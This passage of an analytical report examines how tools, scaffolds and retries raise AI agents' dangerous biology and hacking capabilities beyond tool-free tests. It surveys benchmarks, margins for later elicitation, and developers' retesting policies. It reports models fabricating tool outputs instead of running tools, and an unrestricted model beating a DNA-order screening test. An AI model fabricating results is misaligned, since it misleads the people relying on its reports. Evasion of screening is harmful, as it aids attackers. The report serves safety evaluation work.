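0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about 3%. If it could make three independent attempts at each task and always recognise a correct result, the figure would be 35%. But the agents had no such check and could submit only one answer. In biology, a reliable check often means a laboratory experiment, so retries are likely to help less than they do in hacking.

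Many failures in ABLE happened because models misused tools or didn't use them. Most of the models that didn't refuse the tasks sometimes made up a tool's output instead of running the tool. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before finishing. On the task of running the design model, Kimi K2 averaged 0.48 over all its runs and 0.96 when Cai and colleagues excluded the runs it stopped early. The same exclusion raised DeepSeek's average from 0.29 to 0.97. The higher averages come from only about five runs for Kimi K2 and three for DeepSeek, but they suggest that a scaffold that rejects unfinished work, as Mingbird does for small models, could recover much of the lost performance.

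ABLE's results are also somewhat dated, because the models tested are from 2025. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed ABC-Bench and ABLE, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the newer OpenAI model achieved the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning.

### The same model with and without tools

DRYLAB-Bench asks a model to propose single changes to a protein that would serve a harmful aim, in 30 scenarios. Nobody has to make the proteins, because laboratories had already published measurements of 187,695 such changes. If *R* is the measured effect of a proposed change in the harmful direction, its score is

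*z* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for all the changes measured in the same experiment. Wang and colleagues limit *z* to between −3 and 3, then average the scores of a model's top three proposals, giving more weight to those in which the model expresses more confidence. Random choices would average about zero.

| Condition | Average score, refusals excluded |
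|---|---|
| One answer without tools | 0.359 |
| Up to four rounds without tools | 0.371 |
| One round with tools | 0.407 |
| Up to four rounds with tools | 0.475 |

The first answer, the one-round answer and the final answer with tools come from the same run, so each model's revisions start from the same candidates. Scores rose for 13 of the 15 models between the first answer and the final one. The average gain was 0.116, or 0.091 without Claude Fable 5, which refused 87 of 90 prompts and gained 0.47 on the few it answered.

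By another measure, the effect was small. The share of proposals among the most harmful tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choices would give 10%. The choice of model often mattered more than the tools. Kimi-K3 scored 0.519 without tools, higher than 11 of the other 14 models scored with them.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the tools' information caused the gain, because the models had more rounds to reconsider their answers. The separate test of extra rounds without tools was meant to check this. Its average of 0.371 suggests that extra rounds alone add little, but individual models scored from 1.19 below their first answer to 0.61 above it, and Wang and colleagues consider the test too noisy to rely on. Models cited specific tool results in 75% of their revisions, so they did not ignore the tools. In terms of the earlier four-way comparison, the benchmark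 measures the model alone and the model with tools but not the tools alone, so it can't rule out that an ordinary search program would have done just as well with them.

Tools did not always help. In one scenario, one tool's results were strongly inversely related to the laboratory measurements, another tool gave almost no useful information, and a third was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored about 0.2 lower after using the tools, and two other models scored slightly lower. The remaining seven that answered improved at least slightly. They may have recognized that the misleading tool's results were reversed and learned from them, or the extra rounds may have helped.

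All the models ran at low reasoning effort where the developer offered that setting, which kept costs down. More effort might raise the scores with tools, the scores without them, or both, so neither set of scores is an upper bound.

### From a computer score to the laboratory

A design that scores well on a computer may not work in a laboratory. ABLE included no laboratory tests, partly for safety reasons. DRYLAB-Bench relies on real measurements for about 84% of the final proposals and on software estimates for the rest, but it covers only one change at a time. It cannot show whether several changes would work together or how a modified protein would behave in a living organism.

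Liu and colleagues tested one ABC-Bench task in the laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a robot to join harmless pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, and all three attempts succeeded. A person described the set-up, passed error messages back to the model and later checked the product. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it often failed to check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory someone returned the errors until the code ran. If so, feedback raised the agent's success rate without any change to the model, as it did with the Windows vulnerabilities.

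Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a larger test of harmless designs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview used specialised tools to design proteins that would attach to chosen targets, a common early step in developing medicines. Outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, and the agents succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the set-up, 23% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

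Some of the agents' designs succeeded outside a computer, but most failed even after the agents had screened them. The project used large amounts of computing power, and Anthropic did not run the models without tools.

Practical obstacles can also make a high score less alarming. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, the model set a new record on a test of getting past DNA-order screening. But SecureBio judged that the model's method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

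A developer could therefore argue that someone must still do physical work before an agent's help can lead to serious harm. That argument is reasonable if the attacker in the scenario has no laboratory skills, but it supports an inability claim much less if the attacker is a trained biologist who lacks only the design.

### What a knowledge test can still support

Suppose the hypothetical developer also attests that its model correctly answered 30% of a set of dangerous biology questions, below the 50% in the example from Clymer and colleagues. The attestation would still be true of the model alone. It would also be some evidence about an agent if the agent needed the missing knowledge to choose tools or judge their results and could not look it up.

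The new benchmarks do not show how strong that evidence would be, because none of them compares models' scores on knowledge tests with their scores as agents. The nearest substitute is DRYLAB-Bench's comparison of the same design work with and without tools. Excluding Claude Fable 5, the correlation between the models' average scores in the two conditions is about 0.74. Models that did worse without tools therefore tended to do worse with them, though part of the correlation arises because both answers start from the same candidates. But the developer cannot determine from a ranking whether its model would stay below a limit, and Wang and colleagues found that models with lower first scores tended to gain more. Some of that pattern is a statistical effect, since a model that happens to start with a poor answer has more room to improve.

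Knowledge tests no longer support a claim that the strongest models lack a dangerous capability. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of its four knowledge benchmarks. A developer of such a model would have to argue instead that the model cannot use its knowledge, and supporting that claim requires testing it as an agent. A model that SecureBio had tested earlier, in April 2026, also beat every expert on the knowledge tests, but its results on ABC-Bench and ABLE were less conclusive.

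An attestation that assumes an agent has no access to a particular tool could also fail if the agent can build a good substitute. On another of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average.

Some developers' capability limits already mention connected tools. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so testing against such a limit requires a version of the model that will attempt the tasks. In DRYLAB-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate varied between 50% and 90% depending on how the same requests were worded. The release candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright to take the screening test on which the unrestricted version set the record.

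## Estimates of how much later scaffolds could add

A developer can test its model only in scaffolds that exist when it runs the test, but an attestation may accompany the model for years. To cover agents built during those years, the developer needs to estimate how much later scaffolds could add. Researchers' estimates, drawn from older papers, experiments and trends in test scores, range from a few percentage points to nearly thirty.

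### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may reflect very different improvements, so it is hard to compare tools or scaffolds by the points they add. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) to get the same improvement without the tool or scaffold. If a model trained with compute *C* uses a new tool, and a model without the tool would need training compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

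In one of their examples, a model writes many solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picks one to submit. Training the verifier to judge every step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, raised accuracy by about 8 points. Without that change, a model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one. If accuracy rises by the same number of points every time compute doubles, the 8 points are worth

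200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much training compute.

The data often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, a scaffold called LATS lets a model explore several courses of action and return to the most promising. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem, but that is tiny compared with the compute needed to train a larger model.

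| Type of addition | Compute-equivalent gains | Source of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | More than 13 to more than 43 | Retrieving similar text while predicting the next word |
| Prompting | More than 9 to more than 26 | Including solved examples in the prompt |
| Scaffolds | More than 10 | LATS |
| Choosing among several answers | About 6 to more than 26 | A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions |
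| Better data for further training | About 5 to more than 3,900 | Training to follow instructions |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The largest is the least informative because it comes from people's ratings of how well a model followed instructions, which is what the training aimed to improve, and the same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

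Gains on one benchmark often fail to appear on another. A model called Toolformer learned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. Its gain was more than 20 on questions about facts, but it translated no better than before. Larger models usually gained more from being asked to reason step by step, and when Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate of these gains with newer models, the gains were smaller. They also suspect that researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their methods do best.

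A more basic problem is that the unit greatly exaggerates small improvements when extra training barely helps. If a model without tools cannot do a task at all, no amount of training compute would match the agent, and the ratio is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues left out many agent scaffolds for this reason. The Windows validation test was such a case, since the agents went from no successes to more than half once they had suitable tools. The measure is therefore least informative about the additions that most threaten an inability claim.

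A developer also cannot simply multiply the gains from separate additions. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when two additions help with the same task, so gains of 10 and 8 would together come to less than 80. They had little data on this. In one programming experiment, six successive changes raised the success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, for a combined gain of about 6, although the score fell slightly after three of them.

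Converting compute-equivalent gain back into percentage points is just as uncertain. In the mathematics example, a 14-point margin like the hypothetical developer's would cover a gain of about 41. On a question-answering test that Davidson and colleagues also used, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the compute. At that rate, the same margin would cover a gain of less than 9, below the lower bound for LATS.

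### METR's experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured gains directly, in percentage points. It gave agents 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, web research and numerical estimation. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents.

METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The simplest offered only a shell and a way to run Python programs. The most complex added web browsing, file editing and image reading. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results much.

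| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pretraining only | Simplest | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Simplest | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Fullest | 38% ± 6 |

METR put the gain from OpenAI's further training at 26 points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the fullest scaffold. METR's own work on tools, prompts and scaffolding added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. An agent builder who cannot retrain the model is in much the same position as METR, so the 8-point gain is the better guide to what they could add. Developers who test a model before they finish training it risk missing a gain like the 26 points from further training.

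METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once its model has had competent training for this kind of work. It also explained why either figure could be wrong. It had picked tasks whose difficulty suited the agents of that period, which may have exaggerated the differences between them, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and it left several obvious techniques untried.

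The most important reservation for the hypothetical attestation is that the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities. Developers may have put less effort into training models for those, which would leave more for a scaffold to add. In the guide to its evaluation resources, METR describes the estimates the experiment supports as "very approximate".

### Forecasts for 2026 and how they fared

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found a much larger gap between scaffolds. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. Part of the 29-point difference probably came from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark,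 since the leading scaffolds often had separate prompts for finding a fault, writing tests and trying again.

They then made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best published scores. For RE-Bench they made only a low-elicitation forecast, based on METR's results, because nobody had published high-elicitation scores. They first fitted a straight line to leading models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. They expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one, in effect treating good scaffolding as equal to nearly two years of progress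 in models.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which can be compared with the forecasts for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is the expert level) | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

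The high forecast was 6 points too high for software repair and 16 points too low for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that people had so far put much less work into eliciting performance on Cybench, so the small gap they found between good and simple scaffolds, 11 points, may have reflected this lack of effort more than a limit on what scaffolds could add. A developer who had based a cyber margin on that gap would have made the margin too small.

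The low forecast for software repair was further off. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported results for models all run in the same minimal agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast and 4 points below the best score with any scaffold at the end of 2025. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in a minimal scaffold. Scores therefore reached 90% at least sixteen months earlier than the low forecast had predicted.

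Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out models trained to reason at length before acting. This omission is probably the main reason for the error, because such models can do much of the planning and checking that scaffolds supplied in 2024.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar pattern on SWE-bench. Agents with the best outside scaffolds had their largest lead in late 2024, when their average success rate was almost 40% higher than that of the best model in a minimal scaffold. Until then, a new model in a minimal scaffold had not matched the best agent of the previous generation. In AISI's latest tests, the gap was narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, whether the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference, or whether builders had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest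 models.

The convergence does little to support a signed attestation, because it appears when newer models are compared with older ones, and the attestation covers one fixed model. For example, the release of Claude Opus 4.5 did not reduce how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed its scaffold.

AISI also tried to improve a single model's results on AISI's own cyber tasks. In two weeks of concentrated work, its staff revised the agent's shell tool, its prompts and the way it handled long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points over AISI's previous best scaffold. The new scaffold reached 25% success with about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one.

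### How close to the limit a score may come

Alongside its experiment, METR (2024) published an example protocol for using such estimates. The evaluator measures the agent's score, adds an allowance for later elicitation or training, and compares the total with the capability limit. The whole 95% confidence interval of the measured score must also lie below the limit.

METR considers elicitation sufficient when another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. If a developer's team works for a month without finding large gains, METR regards that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make those gains easy to achieve.

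In the hypothetical case, the model scored 6% with no tools and only one attempt per task, so the estimate can't start from that score. The developer first has to test the best agent it can build, with a realistic number of retries. The allowance then has to cover whatever a later scaffold could add to that agent's score.

The right allowance depends partly on how gains carry over from one starting score to another. A scaffold that raises a score from 30% to 38% may not raise a score of 10% to 18%. The S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used implies smaller gains, in points, when a score is near 0% or 100%. On such a curve, a given improvement multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor whatever the starting score. METR's work multiplied the odds by 1.43, from 0.43 to 0.61. The public scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplied them by 3.3.

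The odds at the 20% limit are 0.25, and dividing them by the expected factor gives the highest odds the tested agent may have. The table shows the corresponding scores next to those from subtracting points.

| Later gain that the developer allows for | Highest acceptable score, subtracting points | Highest acceptable score, dividing odds |
|---|---|---|
| As large as METR's in 2024 (30% to 38%) | 12% | 15% |
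| As large as the public scaffold's (33% to 62.2%) | None | 7% |

AISI's cyber result fits this case better than either row because it concerns hacking and measures the gain over a scaffold that was already good. Subtracting that gain of nearly 10 points gives a ceiling of about 10%. It seems reasonable for the hypothetical claim to lapse above that score, provided the developer keeps the model on its own servers and retests it every few months. An agent that scored 15% or 17%, as in the earlier examples, would pass the test, but the claim should still lapse.

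A developer that releases the weights should choose a lower ceiling, perhaps 7% or less, because it cannot withdraw the model later and other people can add further training as well as scaffolds. METR reported a 26-point gain from training, although that gain started from a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained.

The acceptable score must be lower still to allow for chance. If the agent solves 10 of 100 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 5% to 17%. The developer could be confident that the true rate is below 10% only if the agent solved no more than 4 of 100 tasks, or about 80 of 1,000.

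A scaffold that needs only 13% of the tokens also lets an attacker make almost eight attempts with the tokens previously needed for one. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt would succeed at least once in eight fresh attempts between 10% and 57% of the time, depending on how its chances vary between tasks. The 10% ceiling therefore makes sense only for a test that already allows as many retries as the attacker in the scenario could afford.

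### Whether a margin is more than a guess

The 10% ceiling is arguably a guess, because it rests on two weeks of work on one model, and another team might have gained 3 points or 25. METR admitted that it had no general rule it felt able to defend for turning scores into precautions. It offered one deliberately cautious bound, for agents that could reliably complete only tasks that take a person less than an hour, and today's leading models are far beyond that. Eli and Joel, writing for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly gains from tools and scaffolds grow over time. They called their estimates very rough and concluded that the field needed experiments more than further analysis of existing data.

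A developer that keeps no margin is also guessing, because it assumes nobody will ever build a better scaffold than the one it tested. Of the gains described here, only METR's 8-point gain could plausibly reflect no real improvement. A 10-point allowance may well be wrong, but more evidence supports it than supports no allowance.

Setting the margin too small is worse than setting it too large. If it is too large, the developer pays for extra testing or adds safeguards it did not need. If it is too small, customers receive a dangerous agent certified as harmless. But a developer could use this argument to justify a margin so wide that no useful model would pass. A margin of 29 points, for example, would rule out every inability claim with a 20% limit. A developer who believes that later scaffolds could add that much should rely on safeguards instead of arguing from inability.

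Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, but say it can be smaller if the developer watches how people use the model and can cut off risky additions.

A margin is easier to criticise and correct when the developer publishes the reasoning behind it. The attestation could name the scaffold tested, the number of attempts and the gain allowed for. If someone later shows that a new scaffold adds 12 points to the same model's score on similar tasks, readers can see that an allowance of 10 was too small. However, no margin on the score can make up for a badly chosen limit. METR thought that most of the uncertainty would usually be in the choice of limit, so it saw little benefit in demanding 99% confidence instead of 95%.

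### How quickly published claims age

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) provides some evidence on how long capability claims stay current. It identifies 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education or science. For the 12,668 papers where a comparison was possible, it compares the model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

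The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, but among the 746 papers that stated one, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The tested models were therefore already behind the best at the time of testing, and fell further behind during publication.

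This gap measures the use of older or cheaper models, not of weak scaffolds. It shows how fast a general claim like "AI cannot diagnose this disease" goes out of date, but it doesn't show this for a claim about one named model. A new release does not make GPT-4 more capable. It can still affect an attestation about GPT-4 indirectly, because a stronger model may write a better scaffold for the weaker one, as in the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiments.

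Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that a paper's conclusions may still be correct even if its tests lag behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model or better tools.

Their findings on missing details apply more directly to attestations. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read gave the date of the test. Of the papers that tested reasoning models, 21.2% said whether reasoning was on. If an attestation omits such details, an agent builder cannot tell how far the new product differs from what the developer tested, or how much of the safety margin the difference might use up.

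Small shortfalls in a test set-up can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of the set-up are each 90% effective at drawing out a model's ability, the test captures only 39% of the model's full performance. On that assumption, the hypothetical 6% would correspond to a full score of about 15%. They stress that this treats the nine aspects as independent, whereas in practice strength in one can compensate for weakness in another.

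A model's test score can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used test, on 12 February 2026 and ran key models again, according to its change log. The models' performance improved significantly, and Epoch AI's default chart no longer includes the earlier results.

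## What developers' policies and attestations say about retesting

Epoch AI reran its models because its scaffold had improved. Whether a developer retests for a dangerous capability for the same reason depends largely on its own safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these policies as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

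OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. Anthropic has changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* so much that versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026) are worth comparing. Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) as a way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter includes rules on testing.

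| Document | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | Does an outside company's scaffold count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | A new deployment, agent or change in conditions that might reach a capability limit | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Not named as a trigger |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Further training, integration into OpenAI's systems or a serious incident, if it undermines the earlier reasoning; also a check every six months | OpenAI | Not named as a trigger |
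| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | A large rise in test performance, or six months of better elicitation | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, as part of the six months of improvements |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A report every three to six months; a significantly more capable or riskier model in between | The same two people, joined by the board and a trust in some cases | Not named as a trigger |
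| EU Code of Practice | A material change in the model's capabilities, tools, use or integrations; also a six-monthly update for the most capable models | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, under some conditions |

### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a demanding standard for the first test. Testers use the model's highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They are trying to approximate what the attacker in the scenario could get from the model, so they should also fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The hypothetical developer's single attempt without tools falls far short of this standard.

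Even after such a test, OpenAI regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. It promises to allow for that uncertainty, watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations when necessary. But the framework gives no schedule for the reassessments and no figure for the allowance, so an agent builder can't tell whether the allowance covers a scaffold that adds 2 points or one that adds 20.

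OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability limit, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. Examples include an agent that substantially advances the capability frontier and a significant change to how people can use an existing model, such as major new features, access to fine-tuning or the release of its weights. If OpenAI connected its own model to a shell and a search engine, it would therefore have to consider whether the earlier assessment still applied. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides.

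All the examples concern OpenAI's own deployments. A scaffold from another company could still lead to a reassessment if OpenAI's staff noticed it while monitoring new techniques, but the framework sets no deadline for the reassessment and gives the other company no role in it.

The example about advancing the frontier also fits weaker models poorly. An agent that rose from 6% to 25% in the hypothetical test would cross the limit while remaining far behind the best agents on the market. The general rule would still cover this agent because it had a plausible chance of reaching the limit, but someone at the company would have to suspect that before the test, and a score of 6% gives them little reason to.

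When OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that stayed below the High limit, it assumes by default that the earlier finding also applies to the new model. The new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. OpenAI makes no equivalent assumption for agents, which seems right because a compressed copy usually does the same things slightly worse, whereas connecting better tools in the Windows experiments raised agents' success rate from zero to more than half.

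Some limits already cover agents. OpenAI's Critical limit for cybersecurity refers to "a tool-augmented model", and its Critical limit for biology includes a model that someone can connect to tools and equipment to complete the work without human help. A poor score on a test without tools can't show that a model is below either limit.

The High limit for biology measures how much the model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This partly settles how to treat newer design software. The person in the comparison would not have it, so if an agent runs such software, whatever the software contributes counts toward the limit. The limit therefore tests the whole agent, even if much of the ability comes from the tool. It is less useful for finding out whether the model adds anything to what a person could do today with the same software.

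The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the lower-bound rule. It also requires OpenAI, when it accepts a model's risks, to record its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A list of those conditions would be very useful to agent builders. OpenAI commits to publishing details of its assessments in system cards or similar reports, but it does not specifically promise to publish the conditions.

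For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI also updates its report on the model if it has good reason to think something has materially undermined the earlier reasoning. It gives "integrations into OpenAI's systems" as one possible cause but does not mention integrations into other companies' systems. Every six months, it considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

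The six-monthly check would catch an outside scaffold only if "the model's capabilities" includes what the model can do in the best available agent. A better scaffold would then be a reason to update the report. If the phrase covers only the model itself, nothing changes until OpenAI trains the model again. OpenAI should say which it means, because under the second reading a claim could pass every check for years while agents built on the model improved.

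Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical limits. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and external release. These changes add checks while a model is under OpenAI's control, but an outside company usually builds its agent after external release.

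### Anthropic before and after its rewrite

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. The policy defined this in two ways. The first was a rise in performance on risk-related tests equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The second was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, explicitly including agent scaffolding.

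The second condition could apply to an existing model whose weights had not changed, and it did not distinguish Anthropic's scaffolds from anyone else's. Anthropic measured the six months by the calendar because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves. A calendar rule is crude, but it makes a retest due even if nobody has noticed a dangerous scaffold.

Scaffolds can improve substantially in much less than six months. AISI's staff gained nearly 10 points on cyber tasks in two weeks. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a new assessment every three months. The company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change was reasonable, because the hypothetical developer would learn more from one careful test of a good agent every six months than from two rushed tests of the model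 alone.

In October 2024, Anthropic also replaced two numbers in its first policy, which had set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer below each limit. The new policy instead used a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers and an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. The wide range of estimates for later gains supports that explanation, but an informal forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed buffer.

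Under version 2.2, Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, so evaluators had to test it without any safety training that could hide a capability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a limit, it would treat the model as having crossed that limit.

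The forward-looking part of the assessment required Anthropic to show only that a model was unlikely to reach a limit without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques. It defined these as techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This leaves the status of rented agents unclear, because an attacker who can't build a company's private scaffold may still be able to pay for the product that uses it.

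Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has neither this elicitation standard nor a trigger based on better scaffolds. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must include evaluations of these models' capabilities and an assessment of the remaining risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

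This is an improvement in some respects. The reports come at least as often as under the old six-month trigger, the public can read most of their contents, and they must discuss safeguards as well as capabilities. But version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to repeat its evaluations with newer scaffolds for each report. Anthropic could include a year-old result for an unchanged model if it gave its reasons for relying on it. Readers have to look for the date and set-up of the test to judge whether the result still covers today's agents.

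Anthropic may still test as thoroughly as before, even without the elicitation standard. It still promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and it may do more than the policy requires. The rewrite's broader purpose was to separate what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But an outsider could have criticised a test without tools as a breach of version 2.2, whereas under version 3.4 they would have to argue that the effort was not significant enough.

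Under one rule in version 3.4, a Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic therefore accepts that the work given to a model can bring it within the scope of a new analysis, although this rule concerns only Anthropic's own use.

### The EU Code and expected integrations

The EU Code comes closest to requiring what the hypothetical agent builder needs. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test it with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those it is likely to be used with. To identify these, a signatory looks at the integrations it is planning or considering, and at any it knows other companies already use for similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

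Under this rule, the hypothetical developer should have tested its model with a shell and a search engine, because agents built on similar models routinely have both. It would not have needed to know anything about the company that later built the product.

The Code also requires a signatory to update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Examples include access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, and changes in the AI systems that use the model. This is broader than the corresponding passage in OpenAI's framework, which mentions only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI offers its list as examples, so the two are compatible, but someone who read only OpenAI's document could easily miss that other companies' products matter.

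These rules are limited by what the developer knows, and a company that sells access to thousands of agent builders may know little about most of their scaffolds. The rules also apply only to models that the EU classifies as posing systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable ones. A small model with a weak score might fall outside the Code, even though the laptop experiments with Mingbird suggest that small models can gain the most from a good scaffold.

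### Products that added tools

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, may look like a case in which tools caused a reassessment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it combined the long research tasks of deep research with the remote browser of Operator, both earlier products. It also had a terminal with limited network access and could connect to outside services such as Google Drive. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. It had no definitive evidence that the product could give a novice meaningful help towards severe biological harm.

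ChatGPT agent was a new model in the same family as OpenAI's o3, so its higher classification could reflect new training, new tools or both. To separate the two, OpenAI would have had to give the same tools to an older model, or test the new model without them, and compare the results with the limit. The case shows a developer assessing a product with its tools attached and adding protections for the risks of terminal access, but not that tools alone moved an unchanged model across a limit.

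Better evidence about the model, rather than new tools, led OpenAI to reassess Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the tentative finding in August to recent test results and expert assessments. Further evaluations led to the firm finding on 1 September.

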